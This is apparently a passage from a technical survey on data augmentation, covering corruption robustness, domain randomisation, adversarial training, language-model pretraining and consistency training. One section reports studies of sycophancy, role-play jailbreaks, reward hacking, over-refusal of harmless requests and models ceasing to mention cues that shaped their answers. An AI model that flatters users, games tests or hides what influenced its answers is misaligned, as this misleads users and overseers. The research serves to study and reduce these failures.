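### Similarity between augmentation and corruption

AugMix and AutoAugment both did well on corruptions that were absent from training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that much of this robustness may come from augmentations that resemble the test corruptions, rather than from general insensitivity. Leaving the exact corruptions out of training doesn't prevent this overlap, because different operations can produce similar images. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur.

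To measure similarity, they ran images through a trained network before and after a transformation $t$ and averaged the change in its last hidden layer. This gives a vector $f(t)$ for each transformation. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of augmentations from the scheme and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest sample instead of the average because rare examples can be enough. When training images received a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

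Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 subsets of nine basic transformations. A smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They then built a new benchmark from the ten corruptions, out of 30 candidates, that were least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that a network with ordinary augmentation found both benchmarks about equally hard. The last column below gives the share of each method's improvement over that network that remained on the new corruptions:

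| Augmentation | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Noise in random patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

AugMix and patch noise performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a new set of corruptions AugMix kept most of its advantage over ordinary augmentation, while patch noise lost nearly all of it. Broad schemes such as AugMix are more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. Even so, AugMix's result on the new set overstates how well it generalises, because all the methods did well on one kind of noise in that set. Without that noise and a checkerboard pattern, the error was 57.4% with ordinary augmentation, 57.2% with patch noise and 54.3% with AugMix. AugMix therefore reduced error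 by about three percentage points on quite unfamiliar corruptions, compared with nine on ImageNet-C.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) adds the condition that an augmentation should also produce some images close to the original. In its tests, every method that did so improved overall robustness to corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of domain. A method that restyled images without ever producing a close copy brought no gain. Stylised images did help in the comparison by Mintun and colleagues, but there the network also trained on ordinary photographs.

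### Newer benchmarks and natural shifts

Scores on small corruption benchmarks have kept rising. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined training on generated images repainted in other styles with rule-based augmentation such as TrivialAugment. They reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, with little more than half as many errors as AugMix.

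For large models, a high score on ImageNet-C has become hard to interpret because, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*, datasets collected from the web already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They designed six artificial distortions that are very rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. A large vision transformer, tested on 16 broad classes, classified 99.8% of undistorted images correctly and an average of 57% of distorted ones. After fine-tuning on the same distortions, it classified 88% correctly, so covering them in training added about 30 points even for a model that had trained on billions of images. But 57% is far above the 6% expected from guessing, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers, so large models are considerably robust to distortions they have probably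 never seen. It is unclear how much of this robustness comes from augmentation rather than from the size and variety of the training data.

Natural shifts, such as photographs from another camera or country, are the harder test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a large comparison from 2020, found that robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts.

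*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for driving scenes. Many networks that label every pixel of a street scene were tested on both artificial corruptions and real photographs taken in snow, rain, fog and darkness. Across networks, the correlation between average scores on the two was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. However, a generally better network tends to score higher on both tests, so a correlation across networks does not show that an augmentation that improves one score will improve the other.

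Tests of augmentations on natural shifts give more direct evidence. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) explains why generic augmentations often help little. A horizontal flip changes the direction an animal faces, but animals face both ways at every camera location, so the flip leaves the differences between locations unchanged. A targeted augmentation randomises features that differ between domains and are irrelevant to the label, for example by pasting animals onto backgrounds from other locations. It must also preserve differences between domains that help predict the label.

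Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, tried to do this automatically by mixing training images with unlabelled images from the target domain. They compared two kinds of mixing. One averages the pixels directly. The other averages the strengths of the wave patterns but keeps their positions, which mostly preserves the outlines of objects. Performance on the new domains was:

| Mixing | Wildlife (F1) | Tumours (accuracy) | Birdsong (F1) | Galaxies (accuracy) |
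|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixels | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Wave strengths | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
| Both | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for rare classes. Pixel mixing raised accuracy on galaxies from another telescope by 14 points but lowered it on tissue slides from another hospital by 22. One likely reason for the drop is that blending two slides blurs the cell structure that identifies a tumour. The full method improved all four scores, but it used images from the target domain, so it shows what coverage can achieve when the designer knows the shift in advance. Similarly, *CNS-Bench* (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on generated images of shifted scenes, which improved accuracy on a real dataset with shifts and barely affected accuracy on ImageNet.

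Without such knowledge, recent gains on natural shifts are small. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a vision transformer trained to base its answers on the same evidence after geometric transformations gained 1.5 points on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. It also gained 1.1 points on the original test set, so most of the ImageNet-V2 improvement reflects higher accuracy in general. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and settings, it scored 40.9%, 1.8 points above the best competing method.

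### When random augmentations interfere

In single-source domain generalisation, a model trains on one domain, such as photographs, and has to work on unseen domains, such as sketches. In *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, Cho and Chunara (2025) found that varied random augmentation sometimes does worse than standard training in this setting, even though it seems well suited to it. They suggest that different augmentations of the same image can pull the weights in opposite directions, so that learning from one partly erases what the model learned from another.

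To demonstrate this, they trained a network on MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees and then retrained it on digits at a different angle. Accuracy on the original angle fell to 92.1% when the second angle differed by 30 degrees, and to 25.2% when it differed by 90 degrees. The signs of the gradients for the two angles also disagreed more often as the difference grew.

They tried two remedies. One stores earlier augmented images and replays them. The other periodically averages the weights with an earlier snapshot, but only the 80% of weights that have changed most. Average accuracies on the unseen domains were:

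| Benchmark | Standard training | RandAugment | With replay | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 46.4% | 49.5% | 52.2% | 58.4% |
| Digits | 49.3% | 71.8% | 73.7% | 78.9% |
| Office-Home | 53.9% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59.5% |
| VLCS | 76.9% | 72.4% | 73.8% | 78.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 20.6% | 23.2% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

Interference is a plausible cause of the losses on Office-Home and VLCS, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the digit experiment, the network trained on one angle after another, whereas ordinary augmentation mixes the angles throughout training, so the network is unlikely to forget any of them. Averaging weights also tends to improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to interference. Replay is a more specific test of forgetting, and it recovered only one to three points.

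A simpler explanation also fits the results for individual domains. The distortions may have moved the training distribution closer to some domains and further from others. On Office-Home, where the model trained on everyday photographs, RandAugment raised accuracy on clip art from 40.2% to 45.5% but lowered it on product photographs from 68.7% to 61.7%. On PACS, it greatly improved accuracy on sketches but reduced it on paintings.

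### Domain randomisation in robotics

Robots often learn in simulation because practice is easier there, but simulators reproduce the real world imperfectly. Domain randomisation applies augmentation to the whole environment by randomly varying the simulator's textures, lighting, friction, masses and delays during training, in the hope that the real world will look like another variation.

Tobin and colleagues showed in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017) that the variations used in training need not look realistic. A detector trained only on simulated scenes with random textures located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) tested randomisation on a robot hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. On the real hand, a controller trained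 with all the randomisations reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with zero for one trained without any.

The designer still has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, real conditions may fall outside them, and if they are too wide, the robot has to learn cautious movements that work under conditions it will never meet. In *DrEureka* (2024), Ma and colleagues had a language model propose both the ranges and the reward function. The resulting controllers for a four-legged robot and a robot hand were competitive with human-configured ones.

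### The worst transformation within a budget

Random transformations rarely hit on the change that would hurt a network most. Adversarial training looks for that change directly. It replaces the average in the augmented risk with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

The budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$, usually to one a person would hardly notice. The inner maximum cannot be solved exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it by taking several gradient steps on the image to raise the loss, pulling $\delta$ back within the budget after each step. It then updates the weights on the altered image.

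In a linear approximation, a small input change $\delta$ alters the output by about $\nabla f(x)^\top\delta$. If $\delta$ has length $\epsilon$, the effect is largest when it points along the gradient, where it equals $\epsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|$. In a random direction, the typical effect is only $\epsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the worst change has about 55 times the effect of a typical random one. A network trained with a lot of random noise can therefore still be easy to attack.

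Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, it raised average clean error on CIFAR-10 from 5.4% to 17.3%, even though the altered images kept their correct labels (see the discussion of harm below). It made the networks less sensitive to small changes but not much more accurate on corrupted images. The rate at which predictions changed between successive frames of a slowly changing image fell from 4.3% to 2.2%, while error on corrupted images fell only from 29.0% to 27.2%. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training biased networks towards low frequencies, as training with noise did, and reduced accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 72.6%.

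Another problem is robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Stopping training at the peak worked about as well as most of the more elaborate methods of the time, and ordinary augmentation alone did not significantly improve on early stopping.

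Rebuffi and colleagues got augmentation to work in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) by combining it with averaging the network's weights during training. With CutMix, they reached 60.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range. This was 2.9 points better than the previous best without extra data. In a companion paper, they added images from a generative model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, which raised accuracy to 64.2%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reached about 74% with larger networks and many more generated images, still well below the more than 95% that ordinary training achieves on clean images.

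## Augmentation in training language models

Most of the augmentations discussed so far act on images, where a flip or a small shift rarely changes what the picture shows. Few edits to text are as safe. Deleting "not" from "the drug did not work" reverses its meaning, and even swapping in a synonym can produce unnatural English, such as "powerful tea" for "strong tea".

Language models add a further difficulty, because the text supplies the labels as well as the inputs. Most of these models are autoregressive, which means that they predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_L$, training minimises

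$$-\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Editing the training text usually changes what the model learns to write. If an augmentation replaces "Paris" with "Rome" in a sentence about the capital of France, the model learns to predict a false sentence. One way to avoid this is to corrupt only the inputs and keep the original tokens as targets.

Until recently, developers also had little reason to augment text. They had more of it than they had the compute to train on, so a model usually went through its corpus once. In that case every batch contains new text, and its gradient is on average the gradient of the expected risk, not of the loss on a fixed sample. The model has almost no repeated text to memorise, so there is little overfitting for augmentation to prevent. Augmentation likewise made no difference to the ordinary transformer in the single-pass physics experiment.

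### Repeating a limited corpus

Computing power has since grown faster than the supply of text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, cite a projection that publicly available human writing may run out by 2028. A developer with spare computing power can then train a model on the same text many times.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in their 2023 paper *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They found that up to four epochs, or passes through the data, worked almost as well as the same amount of fresh text. In their formula, $E$ epochs on $U$ unique tokens are worth

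$$D' = U + U R^*\big(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R^*}\big)$$

fresh tokens, where the constant $R^*$ measures how slowly the value of repetition fades. They estimated it at about 15 for autoregressive models. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the unique data, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times.

This formula levels off but never falls, whereas real models eventually get worse. In a 2025 paper, *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied that problem by fixing the data and placing no limit on computation. More epochs and parameters eventually led to overfitting, and much stronger weight decay than usual was the key to preventing it.

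### Changing the inputs and the targets

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether augmentation could keep repeated training useful. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of what standard scaling rules recommend for that size. They always tested it on ordinary next-token prediction, and changed only the training examples, in three ways:

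- Token noise replaces some of the input tokens with a mask symbol or with random tokens. The targets stay the same.
- Reordering either reverses a text, so that the model predicts it from right to left, or moves a middle section to the end (fill-in-the-middle).
- Offset prediction makes the target a token up to two or five places ahead, instead of always the next one.

Only token noise fits the usual explanation of augmentation, since the model has to predict the same token from different versions of the context. With reversal and offsets, the correct output changes with the direction or offset, which a marker at the start of the text indicates. Using them is therefore closer to training on several related tasks than to teaching the model an invariance.

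| Change to training | Lowest validation loss | Reached at epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Random replacement of 15% of tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Masking of 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Reversal of half the texts | 3.910 | 32 |
| Fill-in-the-middle for half the texts | 3.947 | 16 |
| Offsets of 1 to 5, mostly 1 | 3.870 | 60 |
| Offsets of 1 to 5, equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
| Reversal and offsets (mostly 1) | 3.841 | 44 |
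| 15% replacement and offsets | 3.995 | 44 |
| 15% replacement, reversal and offsets | 3.879 | 292 |
| 5% replacement, reversal and offsets | 3.805 | 68 |

The best combination lowered the loss by 0.21, so the model gave the correct next token about 23% more probability (as a geometric average). It also moved the best epoch from 16 to 68. A later best epoch does not always mean a better model. With 15% replacement instead of 5%, the same combination kept improving until epoch 292 but ended up worse than reversal and offsets alone.

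Chen and colleagues think that random replacement works better than masking because the model has to work out from the context which tokens are wrong, whereas a mask symbol marks the gap. The mask symbol also never appears at test time. Training with offsets worked when 64% of the texts used ordinary next-token prediction, but not when all five offsets were equally common and only 20% did. Chen and colleagues describe fill-in-the-middle as giving no benefit, although in their results it lowered the minimum loss by 0.07. It did not delay overfitting, and after that minimum the loss rose faster than without augmentation.

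Noise and offsets interfered with each other, probably because predicting a distant token depends on context that the noise has damaged. Most of these runs used a constant learning rate. When Chen and colleagues lowered it at the end of training, part of the interference disappeared, and the loss for 15% replacement with offsets fell from 3.995 to 3.909. The loss for the best combination fell only slightly, to 3.792, compared with 4.000 without augmentation. This combination averaged 42.9% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 41.0% without augmentation, but scores at this model size are noisy and one of the five fell by almost three points.

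The larger uncertainty is whether the baseline was regularised enough. All the runs used a weight decay of 0.033, and Chen and colleagues left combining augmentation with dropout to future work. A model that overfits after 16 epochs with so little regularisation might have improved as much with stronger weight decay as it did with augmentation.

### Masking on top of weight decay

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested augmentation against a stronger baseline. They trained autoregressive models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million unique tokens, with dropout of 0.1. They tuned the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest model was 3.2, 32 times the usual 0.1.

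They then added a second loss on a masked copy $\tilde x$ of each text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(x) + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(\tilde x).$$

Both terms are the ordinary next-token loss, with the original tokens as targets. The share of masked tokens varies randomly from 0 to 50% across texts. Each training step needs an extra pass through the network, so the method uses more computation to reduce the amount of data needed.

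For the model with 257 million parameters, tuning lowered the loss from 3.880 to 3.422, and masking lowered it further to 3.405. Tuning therefore reduced the loss about 26 times as much as masking did. Weight decay may not account for all of the gain from tuning, because the tuned model also had a learning rate five times higher. The gain from masking was small, but it appeared at every model size and with each of five random seeds, and it grew from about 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest. Masking also helped on computer code at all five sizes, even though the settings were tuned only on web text. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data, based on curves extrapolated to infinitely large models.

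Their explanation is that an overparameterised model can lower its training loss by memorising details peculiar to one context, and masking makes those details unreliable. In a simplified model of text, they prove that masking shifts the solution towards features that recur in other contexts, and that the benefit grows with model size. Consistent with this, the results for individual tokens show that masking helped most after unusual contexts, such as rare names, mixed scripts and broken-up words, even when the next token was common. But the average change in loss combines large changes in both directions, with a fall of at least 1 on 6.6% of tokens and a rise of at least 1 on 5.4%.

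The evidence from benchmarks is weaker. The largest model's most striking gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where its score rose from 45.1% to 55.3%, but random guessing scores 50%.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with weight decay and dropout. The models had about 0.6 billion parameters and were trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.8% for the plain autoregressive model and 47.9% with masked inputs. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 instead gave 50.0%, and dropout of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers gave 51.3%. A dropout rate of 0.5 was too high. Dropout in the attention layers stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved benchmark accuracy.

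Hernández-García and König found that augmentation could mostly replace weight decay and dropout in image classifiers. In language models trained on repeated text, weight decay and dropout gave most of the improvement, and masking added a little. A likely reason is that flips and crops encode the designer's knowledge of what is irrelevant in a photograph, whereas random masking encodes almost no knowledge of language. Random masking of text resembles the uninformed masking of features in the linear models, where much depended on whether the masked features were the ones that mattered.

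### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model applies masking to the whole training objective. For each text it does the following:

1. Draw a masking rate $r$ at random between 0 and 1, and replace each token with a mask symbol with probability $r$.
2. Predict the original tokens at the masked positions from all the visible tokens, on both sides.
3. Add up the losses at the masked positions and divide by $r$, so that lightly masked texts count as much as heavily masked ones.

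The model generates text by starting with a fully masked sequence and filling it in over several steps. The masks change at every epoch during training, so the model almost never gets the same prediction problem twice.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. Autoregressive models were better when computation was limited. In earlier single-pass comparisons, diffusion models had needed up to 16 times as much computation to reach the same loss. With enough repetition, diffusion models were better. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model trained for 50 epochs and the best diffusion model for 500. They estimated $R^*$ at about 500 for diffusion, which makes 100 epochs on the same data equivalent to one epoch on about 91 times as much unique data.

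They attribute the advantage to implicit augmentation. Predicting tokens from random subsets of the others amounts to learning the text in many orders, of which left to right is only one. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) also found a consistent advantage for diffusion across model sizes when data were limited. Its experiments used settings tuned mainly for autoregressive models, so the results may understate how well diffusion models can perform.

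Gao and colleagues tested masking separately from the rest of the diffusion method by giving masked inputs to an autoregressive model that still predicted from left to right. Its validation loss was nearly identical to a diffusion model's, and neither overfitted the way a plain autoregressive model did. Masked inputs therefore seem to account for most of the diffusion model's resistance to overfitting.

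Xu and colleagues went further and questioned whether the advantage survives proper regularisation. Their validation losses on 100 million tokens were:

| Model | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 3.945 | 3.880 | 3.822 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.647 | 3.603 | 3.680 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.471 | 3.422 | 3.367 |
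| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.579 | 3.484 | 3.388 |

With the usual weight decay, diffusion models had lower losses than autoregressive models at every size. With strong weight decay, the autoregressive models had slightly lower losses. This does not quite show that autoregressive models are better, because the figure for diffusion is an upper bound on its true loss and the diffusion models used a weight decay tuned for autoregressive ones. The gap also shrank from 0.108 to 0.021 as the models grew, so diffusion could still have lower losses at larger sizes. But most of diffusion's original advantage came from comparing a method with strong built-in regularisation to one with very little.

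### Paraphrased training text

Paraphrasing comes closer to a label-preserving transformation of text, since a good paraphrase changes the words but keeps the facts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested its effect on knowledge in a 2023 paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a short biography of each, with facts such as birthplace, university and employer. They trained a model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

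A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only about 10% of the test questions correctly. When it was trained on five differently worded versions of each biography, with the sentences in varying order, it answered about 97% correctly. The people were fictional and the extra versions contained no new facts, so the gain must have come from the variety in wording and sentence order.

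Allen-Zhu and Li also examined where the model stored the facts. Without varied wording, a person's employer might not be readable from the model's internal activations until just before it appeared in the biography, after the model had processed the preceding sentences. With varied wording, the activations at the person's name already contained it. A question gives the name but not the preceding sentences, so only the second kind of storage helps the model answer it. In another experiment, some people had varied biographies and others had a single version. Including the varied biographies raised accuracy on questions about the people with a single version from about 4% to about 87%. Augmentation had changed how the model stored facts in general, as one would expect if it affects which features a network learns.

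Developers now use language models to paraphrase real training text. Pratyush Maini and colleagues reported in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) that adding rewritten versions of web pages to the originals made training about three times as fast. In 2026, Konwoo Kim and colleagues found that generating more rephrased versions of each document lowered the loss on web text.

With real text, however, variety is only one possible cause of the gain. Masking uses only the original text and random numbers, so it cannot add facts. A paraphrasing model has learned from other text, so it may expand an abbreviation, supply a missing definition or correct a date. It may also write more clearly than the original author. If a model trained on trillions of tokens rewrites a corpus of 100 million, the student also learns indirectly from the rewriting model's training data.

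Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its model Kimi K2 gives a rough way to separate these effects. Training for ten epochs on the original encyclopaedia-style text gave 23.8% accuracy on a test of factual questions. Ten epochs on a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one epoch on each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. The single rewritten version had no more variety than the original, yet it produced more than two-thirds of the gain. Rewriting must therefore have improved the text in some other way, whether by adding information or by making it easier to learn from.

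Feiyang Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that paraphrasing models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. This is evidence against added knowledge being the main benefit of paraphrasing, since larger models should have more knowledge to add. Added knowledge may still play a role, because even an 8-billion-parameter model has usually trained on far more text than the model learning from its paraphrases. They also found that training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on natural web text, but training on a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster at larger data budgets.

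### Consistency training against irrelevant cues

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Small changes to a prompt can undo the effects of this training. A model may agree with a user's wrong opinion (sycophancy) or answer a dangerous question because it is wrapped in a role-play (a form of jailbreak). *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures of invariance. Its training method pairs each clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

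They compared two methods. Output consistency, which James Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, records the model's own answer to the clean prompt and fine-tunes the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency, a new method, works on the numbers that the network's layers compute. If $h_{\theta,l,t}$ are the activations in layer $l$ at position $t$, and $\theta_0$ are the parameters before this training, it minimises the average over layers and positions of

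$$\big\|h_{\theta,l,t}(\text{wrapped}) - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(\text{clean})\big\|^2.$$

The average covers only the ending that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. Neither method needs correct labels, but the model must already behave well on the clean prompt. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only examples where the model refused the clean request but answered it when it was wrapped in a jailbreak.

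For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large model from Google, the results were:

| Measure | Before | Activation consistency | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided sycophancy | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions (MMLU) | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
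| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

Output consistency almost eliminated jailbreaks on ClearHarm, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would reduce these refusals. Activation consistency stopped fewer jailbreaks but usually caused fewer unnecessary refusals. Its effect on sycophancy in this model was within the margin of error. Both methods worked better on the smaller Gemma 3 27B, where they raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy from 67.8% to about 80% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary questions.

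The two methods changed the network differently. In a smaller model, output consistency moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the answers became more alike. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extended the approach to attention patterns and the hidden states of feed-forward layers.

Later studies examined what happens when the assumptions fail. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained models to misbehave and then applied consistency training. Activation consistency reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its tests, by 55 percentage points on average. But it increased sycophancy by 19 points and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. A model that is already sycophantic may give a bad answer even to the clean prompt, and training then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.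 Across several consistency methods, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama models without prior instruction training and hardly changed in those with it.

Matching whole answers can also make a cue's influence harder to detect, because a clean answer never mentions the cue and output consistency therefore penalises any mention of it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that after output consistency training, the model mentioned the cue much less often on questions where the cue had changed its answer. Their alternative samples many answers to both prompts and rewards the model for choosing the suggested option equally often with and without the cue, leaving the explanation unconstrained. It reduced the influence of unfamiliar kinds of cue at least as well as output consistency training and mostly preserved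 mentions of the cue. It needed only 64 training questions instead of about 2,000, but 128 sampled answers to each version of every question.

Some cues are correct, and consistency training can suppress these too. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four consistency methods on the same 1,213 questions. They then took questions that the models answered wrongly without help and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong one. After training, both kinds of suggestion had lost about the same amount of influence, with differences of −2 to 7 percentage points. The objective makes this likely, because a model can minimise it by ignoring every suggestion. Changing the targets to account for whether the suggestion was correct mostly weakened the whole effect.

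The invariance was also narrower than one might expect from the objective. All the training cues came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues compared cues of similar initial strength, activation consistency removed 82% of the harmful influence in Llama for cues before the answer options, but only 17% for cues after them. Output consistency training also worked at the end of the prompt when the training cues appeared in four different positions, though in Llama this change halved its effect at the start. Robustness to image corruptions similarly depended heavily on what the augmentation had covered.

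After training, a few attention heads still carried the cue to the answer, as they had before. Resetting them to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. The training had weakened the cue's influence without removing the mechanism behind it. Gupta and colleagues point to a different objective in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, a 2026 study that rewarded correct answers instead of consistent ones. Its training cues were correct half the time, and its models kept their performance when the cue was right.

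## When an augmentation makes no difference

An augmentation may have no effect on the trained model, or it may change the model without improving its predictions. The mechanisms described so far imply when to expect each outcome. Researchers have also tried to predict, before or during training, whether a transformation will help.

### The model is already invariant

Suppose a model gives the same output on $x$ and $Tx$ whatever values its parameters take. Then $R_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = R_n(\theta)$ for every $\theta$, the variance penalty is zero, and every training step has the same gradient with or without augmentation. For example, if a spam filter uses only word counts, shuffling the words of an email leaves its input unchanged, so training on shuffled emails produces the same filter.

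If a model has part of a symmetry built in, augmentation can only add the rest. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict an energy level of a molecule from the positions of its atoms. Random rotations and shifts lowered the average error of a network with no built-in symmetry from 52.7 to 36.5 millielectronvolts. They lowered the error only from 34.2 to 30.2 for a version whose output doesn't change when the molecule is shifted. The shifts could not affect that version, so its smaller gain must come from the rotations.

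A network may also become invariant during ordinary training. The penalty is then close to zero at the end, but it was positive earlier and may have influenced which features the network learned.

### Directions that the model does not use

For a linear model the penalty is $w^\top C w$, which is zero if the transformations move inputs only in directions to which the model gives no weight. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for instance, are always black. A linear model that starts from zero never puts weight on such a pixel, because the gradient for that weight is proportional to the pixel's value. Adding noise to the pixel therefore leaves the minimum-norm solution unchanged. (If the weight starts at a random value, the noise shrinks it towards zero, but this matters only for test images with a mark in the corner.)

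In an overparameterised model, even very weak augmentation can change the solution, as in the earlier example with jitter on one coordinate, so a small transformation may still help or harm. Bouyahia and colleagues, by contrast, argue that transformations with a small group diameter offer little regularisation.

### Enough real data

Augmentation that respects a symmetry helps by reducing variance, which also falls as the dataset grows. In the earlier regression with 100 inputs and a symmetry that reverses their order, augmentation lowered the excess risk from 1.01 to 0.34 with 200 examples. With 100,000 examples, the same formulas give 0.0010 without augmentation and 0.0005 with it. Augmentation still halves the excess risk, but the reduction is negligible compared with label noise that has a variance of 1.

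In image classifiers, too, the benefit tends to shrink as the training set grows, as the exchange rates on CINIC-10 showed. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, trained networks that average their outputs over transformed copies. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than without averaging when training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 10 points higher with the full training set. More data from the same distribution may not remove the benefit under distribution shift, because those data do not determine what the network does on other kinds of input.

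In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) found that the best distortion strength on CIFAR-10 increased with the size of the training set, even though smaller sets could gain more from augmentation (3.0 points against 1.5 in one comparison). They hypothesise that strong distortions leave too little signal in a small dataset. Whatever the cause, a strength chosen on a small subset may be too weak for the full data.

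### Irrelevant to the task but not without effect

A transformation can be irrelevant to the task and still change the model. In the earlier example with one strong direction and 10,000 irrelevant weak ones, the smallest-norm fit used the weak directions to match the label noise. If we add noise of variance 1 to the weak directions only, the model fits about half of the label noise. The weights on the weak directions halve, and the test error they cause falls from about $0.01\sigma^2$ to $0.0025\sigma^2$. The augmentation contains no information about the label and helps only by shrinking these weights.

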